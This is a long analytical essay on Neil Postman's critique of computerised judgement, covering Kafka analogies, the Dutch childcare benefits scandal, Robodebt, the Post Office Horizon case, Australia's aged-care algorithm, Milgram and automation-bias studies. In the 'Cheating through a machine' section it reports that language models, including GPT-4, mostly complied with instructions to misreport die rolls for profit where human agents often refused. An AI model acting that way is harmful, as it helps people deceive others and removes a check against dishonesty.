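In *Technopoly*, Postman compares people judged by computers to Josef K., the main character of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* (1925), who is arrested without being told what he has done or who has accused him. Postman writes that "the computer turns too many of us into Josef Ks." He argues that a computer's judgement can count against people without anyone having to reveal its sources, and that nobody asks who put the data in, for what purpose, for whose convenience or on what assumptions.

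On the first morning of the novel, K. asks who accuses him and what authority is conducting the proceedings, and he spends the rest of the book looking for somebody who can tell him. Postman's bank customers and students accept the answer they are given and go away. People who don't think of asking might learn to do so at school, which is roughly what Postman recommends, but somebody like K., who has asked everyone he can find, needs an institution that has to answer.

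### Kafka or Orwell

Solove worked out the comparison in detail nine years after Postman. American judges, politicians and journalists usually described databases as Big Brother, the all-seeing government in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Solove thought this had led the law to protect the wrong thing, because a law designed to keep secrets can do little about a file of ordinary facts. Big Brother does harm by watching, because people who fear being watched begin to censor themselves. But most of what a database holds, such as a person's occupation, marital status or hobbies, is not embarrassing. Marketing companies also want to study individuality and sell to it rather than crush it, as Big Brother does. And machines do most of the watching, which people mind less than being watched by a person.

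In Kafka's *The Trial*, the harm comes from being powerless. An organisation makes decisions about people from a file that they cannot see, correct or keep from other uses. Solove finds "no diabolical motive" behind this, only thoughtless decisions by junior staff who follow rigid routines. For example, an arrest for civil disobedience in the 1960s could appear in a database as disorderly conduct, just as a vandal's arrest would. The record is true, but it will mislead an employer who reads it. Solove says that databases worsen the power of bureaucracies but do not create it. In one of his examples, which involved no computer, the police gave shopkeepers flyers that wrongly listed a man as an active shoplifter, and he almost lost his job.

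Solove cites Postman for his comparison of Orwell with Aldous Huxley, whose *Brave New World* describes a state that controls people through pleasure. Postman thought Huxley described American life better. Solove sets both novels aside here because each describes power that somebody uses for a purpose, whereas the court in *The Trial* barely cares about K.

Some scholars doubted the comparison from the start. The Daily Princetonian (2001) quoted the computer scientist Edward Felten, who did not think either novel was a perfect analogy. Stanley Corngold, who taught courses on Kafka at Princeton, saw no parallel between worries about online privacy and the events of the book. Corngold's objection seems right for a mailing list, since the people on it face no judgement, but wrong for a credit bureau or a benefits office. Solove applies the comparison to all three.

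Solove later drew a harsher lesson from the same novel, in which K. hurries to arrive by nine o'clock though his summons gives no time of day. In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue that Kafka's characters submit without being forced and then blame themselves. They conclude that privacy laws have failed because they give people control over their data, which people promptly give up. They want the law to limit what organisations can do with data, whatever people have agreed to. A novel cannot show how people behave, and Solove and Hartzog admit that Kafka exaggerates, but they also offer more direct evidence that people don't read privacy notices.

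### Poverty, race and profit

Postman counted both dentists and steelworkers among the losers. *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, shows that the burden falls much more heavily on the poor. In 2006, Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to automate its decisions about welfare. Over three years the state turned down about a million applications, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. Many people lost their benefits for "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missed phone call or a mislaid document. The state cut off Omega Young's medical cover after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal.

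Eubanks also studied a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child neglect. It uses the county's own records, including those of public mental health and drug treatment services. People who pay privately for the same treatment leave no such record, so poor families look riskier partly because the county has more data on them. This is a strong objection to the data, but it does not show that the tool does more harm than good. In a later randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff screening reports could see the score.

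Safiya Noble, who studies information and technology, describes a harm that people can suffer without having a file. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), she recounts typing "black girls" into Google around 2010 and finding pornography at the top of the results. Correcting a record could not have solved this, because no record of any particular girl was wrong. Noble argues that the problem arises because people treat Google like a library when it is an advertising company. Her evidence is mostly individual searches, so it cannot show how common such results were, or how much of the fault lay in the ranking and how much in what people published and clicked on. But Google later changed the results, so it had some power over them.

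Solove found no motive behind the database, but Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argues that the motive is profit. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she describes how Google, short of money after the dot-com crash, began to use the by-products of searches to predict which advertisements a person would click on. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. She uses "behavioural surplus" to mean data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. If this surplus earns the money, companies will keep looking for more of people's lives to record, even if their employees care little about those people.

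Zuboff thinks these companies can steer behaviour as well as predict it, but her evidence for steering is thinner. In *The postman always rings twice*, the essayist Rob Horning takes up the word "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that repeats an industry's exaggerated claims as if they were warnings. One of Vinsel's examples is the belief that targeted advertisements control people's minds. Horning does not mention Zuboff, but the objection applies to her.

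### Linking voter rolls to Social Security

A government can also gain power by connecting databases it already has. In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with each other. That spring, the Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records. Until then, officials had looked people up one at a time, usually with a number from an immigration document, so they could not check citizens born in the country. After the change, a state could upload its whole voter roll to be checked.

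Texas compared more than 18 million voters with the federal records and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 possible non-citizens. Counties wrote to these people, who had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. In Travis County, which includes Austin, about a quarter of the people on the list had already proved their citizenship to the state when they registered. Social Security records can be out of date for people who have become citizens, because the agency keeps them to pay pensions, not to check voters.

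Asking Postman's questions about who put the data in, and for what purpose, would have exposed the problem immediately. The voters were better off than Josef K., because they learned from the letter what the doubt was and how to settle it. The result was also useful because it showed that there were very few possible non-citizens, one for every 6,600 voters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

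In the Netherlands, parents receive childcare benefit in advance and the tax office checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the office used a risk model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with high scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewers got no explanation for a family's high score. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" was one of the model's categories. Amnesty says people without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores as a result.

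The worst of the damage came after the review. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare, and the tax office read the law to mean that anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 had to repay the full €12,000. If officials decided that the parents had acted on purpose or with gross negligence, the family could not pay by instalments. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Debts drove families into poverty and couples into divorce, and some children went into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

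The number of victims is in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*. The government first expected several thousand victims but eventually compensated 44,000 people, most with €30,000 or more. *NRC*'s sources say that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, which would put the mistaken payments at €600 million or more.

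Most of the disputed cases concern parents whose benefit the tax office had stopped, apparently without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. The government counted this as proof of bias. Records of the letters existed, and the Government Audit Service has since found them accurate, but the politicians in charge kept the compensation staff from using them. The ministry did not explicitly deny *NRC*'s findings, and said that nobody could give a sound figure without reassessing every file. The tax office had ruined families by trusting its records over what parents told it. If the sources are right, the government then made the mistake of ignoring accurate records when it handled compensation.

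Ministers are still dealing with the consequences. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government is not, for now, reassessing the files of all the children who went into care, despite promising to. A week later, Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, had to step in again to prevent delays. In 2017, as a lawyer at the tax office, Palmen warned her superiors in writing that they were treating parents unlawfully, but they ignored her.

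*Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's list of questions and answers, describes the risk model as a small but important part of what people often call an algorithm scandal. The tax office's strict repayment rule did most of the harm, and the model helped determine who suffered it. If the office had kept the rule but picked families by hand, many would still have owed a whole year's benefit over a missing receipt, and officials could have chosen families by nationality without a model. If it had kept the model but asked parents to repay only what they could not account for, the model would still have discriminated, but most of the families it picked would have faced an unpleasant inspection and a small bill.

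### Machines, owners and policy

Horning thinks Postman's kind of criticism misses this. He finds Postman's five ideas about technology hard to dispute, but calls Postman's arguments "basically reactionary". Horning sees capitalism as the larger problem, and says Postman stops short of criticising it. He also argues that Postman treats people as weak by nature and bound to succumb to television, which brings back the determinism Postman said he rejected. People are then left to resist privately, by fighting their own bad habits. Horning wants them to set limits on technology together, through politics.

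Postman had already answered some of this. In Stuttgart, he said that the computer cannot supply a moral framework or explain why people fight one another, then asked, "Does one blame the computer for this? Of course not." He said it was only a machine. He ended the speech with the cartoon possum Pogo, who had met the enemy and found that "he is us". In *Technopoly*, Postman also writes that entrepreneurs have an interest in raising the public's hopes, because revealing a new technology's drawbacks would be bad for business. But he adds that if there is a conspiracy, it is that of "a culture conspiring against itself".

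Postman's best reply is his argument that automating a university, a court or a political party leaves the defects in its ideas untouched and distracts people from asking whether the institution is needed or how to improve it. He calls the computer "the talcum powder of the mind". In this account the fault lies in the institution and the computer hides it, which is a fair description of a modern risk model attached to a cruel rule.

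The rest of Postman's reply is weaker. He says that nobody blames an elephant for its appetite, and that the computer "has a nature, as well", with an agenda of its own. Unlike the elephant's appetite, the use of citizenship in the Dutch tax office's model was a choice that somebody there made. Postman also writes in the introduction to *Technopoly* that the real argument is between technology and everybody else, which would put the tax officials on the same side as the parents. Pogo's remark has a similar fault, because if the enemy is all of us, no minister has any particular reason to resign.

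Horning's explanation does not quite fit the Dutch case either. The tax office is a public body and did not pursue parents for profit. Dutch politicians had demanded a hard line after newspapers reported that gangs were defrauding the benefits system. Ownership explains much more about Google, where the search for revenue shaped what the company recorded. The technology matters in both cases because it changes what an institution can practically do. Texas could hardly have compared 18 million voters with federal records by hand, but its officials still had to decide what to do with the list.

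Postman's question "for whose convenience" is worth asking about any of these systems, but in *Technopoly* he seldom names anyone in answer. Eubanks names IBM and Indiana governor Mitch Daniels, who wanted to privatise the welfare offices.

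## How responsibility moves from people to machines

Postman had an explanation for why it is so hard to name anyone. In three pages of *Technopoly*, Postman argues that computers help officials disown their decisions, in roughly these steps:

1. People say "The computer calculates" when they mean "We use the computer to calculate".
2. The shorter sentence makes the machine its subject, so the computer seems to have reasons and intentions of its own.
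3. A computer that can decide can also decide badly, or fall ill, and then nobody at the office is at fault.
4. The people in charge can pursue foolish or inhuman goals "without excessive remorse", because the computer appears to be the one pursuing them.

Postman called this transfer of responsibility the agentic shift. He thought bureaucrats naturally liked a technology that creates "the illusion that decisions are not under their control", and that the public let them get away with it. He was amazed at how obediently people accepted explanations beginning with "The computer has determined", which he called Technopoly's equivalent of "It is God's will". He admitted that he had used such phrases himself when cornered as a university administrator, and that nobody had ever replied, "Garbage in, garbage out."

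Making the computer the subject of a sentence probably matters less than Postman thinks. People say that a lorry delivers bread, but they don't excuse the driver when it hits a cyclist. Postman also treats two opposite excuses as the same. "The computers are down" depends on the machine having failed, while "The computer has determined" depends on its being right. A bank teller who gives the first excuse is usually telling the truth, since they cannot see the balance and did not choose the system. An administrator who gives the second could often have looked further but chose not to.

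Postman supports the argument with the work of the psychologist Stanley Milgram and the example of Adolf Eichmann. Researchers have since cast doubt on the conclusions he drew from both.

### Milgram's volunteers

Milgram ran his obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. In the best-known version, 40 men took part, one at a time, in what they thought was research on memory. Each man tested a "learner" in the next room on pairs of words and pressed a switch after every wrong answer. The 30 switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases. Twenty-six of the 40 went to 450 volts.

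That is higher than the average across his experiments. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined the 21 versions in which obedience meant going to the maximum voltage, and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants did so. Milgram thought people obeyed because entering a chain of command put them into an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes and no longer felt responsible.

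In Milgram's experiments a man in the room gave the orders, whereas a bank's computer gives the teller none. Postman extends the comparison to computers by speaking of "a more abstract agent", but Milgram's results suggest that authority weakens as it becomes more remote. When the experimenter left and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers went to the end. Postman gets more support from the version in which somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer only did a subsidiary task, where 37 out of 40 stayed until the end. A computer puts a similar distance between an official and the person whose payment stops. Milgram's results are therefore better evidence that computers make harm easier by keeping the victim out of sight than that they do so by letting officials shift the blame to them.

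Milgram also asked volunteers to divide the responsibility among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed and those who had refused both gave the experimenter about 38 per cent. Those who had obeyed took 36 per cent themselves and gave the learner 25 per cent, while those who had refused took 48 per cent and gave the learner 13 per cent. On these figures, compared with those who refused, the people who obeyed moved responsibility mainly to the victim.

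The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher reject the agentic state. They think volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter's cause of advancing science and believed that what they were doing was worthwhile. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, they trace their doubts to a mock prison they ran with the BBC, where they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men did not automatically adopt their roles. The prisoners came to identify with one another and overturned the guards' authority. Later, without being ordered to, a committed group conspired to set up the much harsher regime they wanted.

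Some evidence from the shock experiments supports them. The last of the four set phrases told volunteers that they had no other choice, and in Jerry Burger's partial repeat, published in 2009, nobody who heard it carried on. If volunteers were merely obeying, the plainest order should have worked best. *Shock Treatment* describes work in which present-day observers read Milgram's accounts of his different versions and estimated how far each would make them identify with the experimenter. The higher their estimates, the more volunteers had obeyed. But these observers were guessing about events half a century earlier, and Milgram never measured identification. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea directly with an online imitation of the task. In two of its studies, people who thought they were helping neuroscience continued for longer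 than those who thought they were helping social science, but a third study did not repeat the result.

The dispute is not settled, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reviews other explanations psychologists have offered, such as the awkwardness of defying somebody in public. The dispute affects Postman's critique because the two readings imply different attitudes among officials. If Milgram was right, an official who harms people feels that the decision belongs to someone else, whereas if Haslam and Reicher are right, the official believes in the purpose and may well be proud of it.

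### Eichmann without a computer

Postman wrote that if Eichmann had been able to say that a battery of computers had sent the Jews to the crematoria, he might never have had to answer for his actions. The remark depends on a picture of Eichmann that most readers get from Hannah Arendt. She reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem and saw a shallow careerist who did not think about what he was doing. She called this "the banality of evil".

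Historians have since found that Eichmann acted with a good deal of conviction. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* examines the conversations he recorded in Argentina in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. Eichmann said there that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million of the Jews he had counted as enemies, and he regretted not having done more. His conduct in Hungary also suggests that he was not only carrying out instructions. In July 1944 the Hungarian regent stopped the deportations and had a train from the Kistarcsa camp turned back. A few days later Eichmann's men returned, kept the leaders of the Jewish council in an office so that they could not raise the alarm, and took the prisoners away.

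Some of Arendt's defenders reply that she meant Eichmann was thoughtless, which a fanatic can be, and that she had seen only a small part of the Sassen material. That may be enough to defend Arendt, but it does not help Postman, whose example has to be a man for whom the excuse was close to the truth.

The trial also shows how a court might have treated a defence that blamed computers. Eichmann already blamed an abstract agent, the chain of command, and described himself as a small cog in it. The judges held that responsibility increases with distance from the person who uses the fatal instrument. They rejected his defence, and Israel hanged him in 1962.

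### Laundering, sinks and crumple zones

Later writers have split the agentic shift into parts that Postman did not separate.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham coined the term "agency laundering". People launder their agency when they hand a task to a technology or process for which they are responsible, describe it as neutral or reliable, and so make it harder for others to demand an account from them. The philosophers' examples include Facebook, which let advertisers target people interested in topics such as "Jew hater", as ProPublica found in 2017. Facebook explained that an algorithm had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles. This was true, but Facebook had built the algorithm, sold advertisements with it and left its output unchecked. Postman describes something that happens to a whole culture through its habits of speech, whereas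 laundering is done by a particular person or company, so others can accuse them of it and they can defend themselves.

The economist Dan Davies focuses more on how organisations are arranged than on people's motives. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" if it breaks the link between the people who make a decision and the people it affects, so that complaints don't reach anyone who could change it. In 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's airport without the right papers, and staff of the airline KLM put them through an industrial shredder, as the government's instructions required. The staff could not change the rule, and the officials who wrote it were not there. This sink did not depend on a computer or on anyone trying to avoid blame. Davies's idea explains why a sensible employee may be unable to help, and why an organisation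 with such a sink stops learning from its mistakes.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described responsibility moving the other way. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame when a complex system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its owners. In a clear example from March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's factory emergency braking while its own software was in control. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which a person had to watch a machine for hours with almost nothing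 to do.

Postman expected machines to draw blame away from people. He didn't consider that an institution might protect a machine's reputation by blaming whoever was working with it.

### Cheating through a machine

The best test of Postman's claim that delegating to a machine eases the conscience comes from experiments on AI. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which people roll a die in private and earn one US cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, an honest player earns about 35 cents, while someone who always reports a 6 earns 60.

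In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people at random to one of four ways of reporting:

| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

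A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. The researchers had predicted that people would cheat most where they could get the machine to lie without spelling out the lie, as the dial allows. They had not expected so much cheating among people who wrote the rules themselves. Those people had to specify, for instance, that a 2 should become a 6, yet more of them cheated than when people reported the number in person. Of the study's conditions, this one is closest to the computers of 1990, which followed explicit rules.

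The dial figure may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as a request to cheat. Some people may have chosen a middle notch without thinking of it as lying. The stakes were also tiny, and the machine harmed no specific person.

In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked the machine for more cheating. This counts against Postman, who thought the computer had a special power to relieve people of responsibility. The important factor seems to be how vague an instruction can be, and a manager can be just as vague with a subordinate. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully even though the researchers paid them to comply, while the language models, including GPT-4, overwhelmingly did as they were told.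 Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. An office that replaces its clerks with software may therefore lose people who would have refused to cheat, even if the person in charge feels just as responsible as before.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made such a replacement on a large scale. Australians on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. The tax office has only the totals that employers report, usually for a year or for the period of a job. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used software to compare the two records. If a claimant did not explain a difference, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

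Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman earns $1,300 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims $600 in each of the other 13. The software averages her $16,900 income over the whole year and treats her as having earned $650 in each fortnight she claimed, which would have reduced her benefit by $250. It produces a debt of $3,250, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right result only for people with a steady income, which people on benefits seldom have.

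Staff had used averaging before, but they looked at about 20,000 mismatches a year and often checked with employers. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and claimants had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be years old. The department demanded about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected roughly $750 million. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay $112 million in compensation. It agreed to pay another $475 million in September 2025.

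A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the Robodebt scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposal did not comply with the law, but the version that reached cabinet the next year omitted their warning. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. The Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times.

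People therefore decided on Robodebt, and investigators could name them, but it is less clear that they hid behind the computer. In December 2016 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, said on television that the government would track people down and that some might go to prison. That sounds much more like Haslam and Reicher's believer than Postman's evasive bureaucrat. The department avoided accountability through legal procedure instead. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. The department did not appeal, which would have led to a public decision, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. Davies's accountability sink describes this well, since claimants won their cases but the department did not change the scheme in response.

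### The Post Office and its software

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as small businesses, were contractually liable for shortfalls. When Horizon showed one, many paid the difference from their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other bodies prosecuted almost a thousand people, mostly for theft or false accounting. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

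One fault in Horizon came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when the screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000, and she appeared to be £24,000 short. Anyone who trusted the accounts would have concluded that the money was missing.

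English law made it easy to trust computer records. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on one had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome now that computers were everywhere. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A defendant can rebut this presumption, but a sub-postmistress could hardly do so when the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs for Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Seema Misra, whom a jury convicted in 2010 of stealing about £75,000, had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults. She went to prison while pregnant. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption.

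In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more at once.

Postman's comparison with "God's will" describes the courtroom in these cases fairly well, because courts treated the printouts as authoritative without good reason. But his agentic shift predicts that people will blame the computer, whereas the Post Office insisted that Horizon was robust, which meant the fault had to lie with the sub-postmaster. This is an especially cruel example of Elish's crumple zone, since the people who took the blame had not even operated the machine badly. The Post Office's own lawyers and investigators decided whether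 to prosecute, and in England and Wales they could bring cases without asking the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

### Australia's aged-care tool

Australians are now disputing a similar arrangement. Since 1 November 2025 the Support at Home programme has paid for help such as nursing and cleaning for older people who live at home. An assessor interviews the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then uses the answers to set the level of funding in three layers: what the person can do, how far other people already meet their needs, and complications that make their case harder.

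Assessors must accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support, according to guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The software still has an override function, but staff may use it only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. A person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask for a review. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could exercise clinical judgement over the algorithm's results.

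The department's reasons are worth considering. Money is limited, and a generous assessor in one town would leave less for people in another. The algorithm gives the same level to people who give the same answers. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the Australian National Audit Office, also reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and arguments over each result would presumably lengthen the queue.

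The evidence behind the algorithm is weaker than the department suggests. One of its prepared questions for assessors reads, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asks how anyone can know the outcome will be correct. In its answer, the department cites more than 22,000 trial assessments. But the consultants Taylor Fry, who reviewed the trial data, mainly judged whether it could support a system working alongside human funding decisions. They said their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

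The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he also found that it had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining and publishing the rules of automated decisions and on having a body to audit them. He called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an email among the released documents that it was not one, but conceded that the equations for the third layer did not appear in the published rules. Both may be right, because a formula an expert could check is still a black box to someone who has never seen it. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October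 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this information to reproduce a result.

Nobody knows how often the tool gets a case wrong, and the Ombudsman did not test this. The journalist Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, reports that 834 people have challenged their results, nearly five times the previous year's rate, and that only 13 per cent of the completed reviews changed the result. That low figure is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because a reviewer who has to apply the same criteria to the same answers will usually get the same result. She also quotes the researcher Kathy Eagar, who told senators that one point on the tool's functional score could mean the difference between about $41,000 and about $80,000 a year for people with otherwise identical needs.

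Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* applies the idea of agency laundering to the tool. The charge seems partly right. The department did not hide the algorithm from assessors, and told them that the rules leave them no choice. But the government calls it a decision-support tool, and a human delegate formally makes each decision under the Aged Care Act. This suggests that somebody weighed the case, although the delegate had no power to reach any other result. The problem differs from automation bias, in which people follow a machine because they trust it. Here an assessor may be sure that the machine is wrong and must still accept its result.

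Politicians of several parties want to change this. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee has called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. The government prefers a narrower route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and it has ordered an independent review due in the first half of that year. Its plan gives the final say to the System Governor, who heads the department that runs the tool. The providers' association Ageing Australia welcomed this as "people making decisions about people". A family with a hard case would at least know who made the decision, but the assessor who visited them would still be unable to make it.

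## How far people defer to machine advice

Australia's aged-care assessors accept the algorithm's result because the rules require it. Postman, by contrast, was amazed by people who he thought obediently accepted explanations beginning "The computer shows" of their own accord.

Postman relied only on his own observations, which have more than one explanation. A bank customer who leaves quietly after hearing that the computer shows an overdraft may believe the computer, or may think that arguing with the teller is pointless. To tell the two apart, researchers need people who are free to reject the machine's answer, a machine that is sometimes wrong, and a measure of how people do without it. Three studies from 2026 come close to meeting these conditions, but their figures for how often people follow wrong advice range from about 4 to 80 per cent.

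### Omission, commission and aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like a driver who follows a satnav down a closed road. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, like a nurse who misses a falling pulse because the alarm did not sound.

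Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured errors of omission in an experiment published in 1999. Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When it occasionally failed to prompt them, they responded to 59 per cent of the events, while students working without it responded to 97 per cent. The 2026 studies measure only errors of commission, so they do not show how often people fail to act when a machine does not prompt them.

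People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's output when it is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

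Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues named algorithm aversion in 2015. They let people tie their pay to either human forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and two colleagues found almost the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

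The two results are compatible because Dietvorst's volunteers had seen the machine fail and most of Logg's had not. Postman's bank customers were probably more like Logg's volunteers, since banks seldom disclose how often their computers are wrong.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The highest figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint that reports three experiments with hypotheses registered in advance. The pooled analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants solved puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

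Participants with access to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Another 238 people could use the chatbot. They got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong.

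News reports differ on how often people followed the wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, gives about 80 per cent, the rate in the first experiment (79.8 per cent). Across all the experiments it was 73.2 per cent. Both figures cover only cases in which people opened the chat, which they did for about half the puzzles in the first experiment. In that experiment, they therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the puzzles for which the chatbot would have given one.

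Even 42 per cent overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, which many people would have given without help. Access to wrong answers lowered the overall score by 14.3 points, and only people who opened the chat could have been affected. If the rest did as well as people working alone, those who opened the chat gave about 27 fewer correct answers in every 100 because of the wrong advice. On this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the people who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

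Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of a chatbot's answer "cognitive surrender". They infer surrender from people's answers, counting every case in which someone opened the chat and then gave its wrong answer. This would include someone who had reached the same wrong answer alone before consulting the chatbot.

People's confidence is the better evidence of poor scrutiny. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for those without it. Their scores differed by only about 5 points, since the chatbot was wrong roughly half the time. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

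### Time pressure and pay

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they scored 32.6 per cent, against 46.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. But the time limit hardly changed how often people who had opened the chat followed a wrong answer (72.3 per cent with the limit and 74.6 per cent without). When the chatbot was right, hurried people who used it regularly solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles, much better than people with unlimited time and no help.

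In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they asked the machine for an answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback caused this, because the same people got both.
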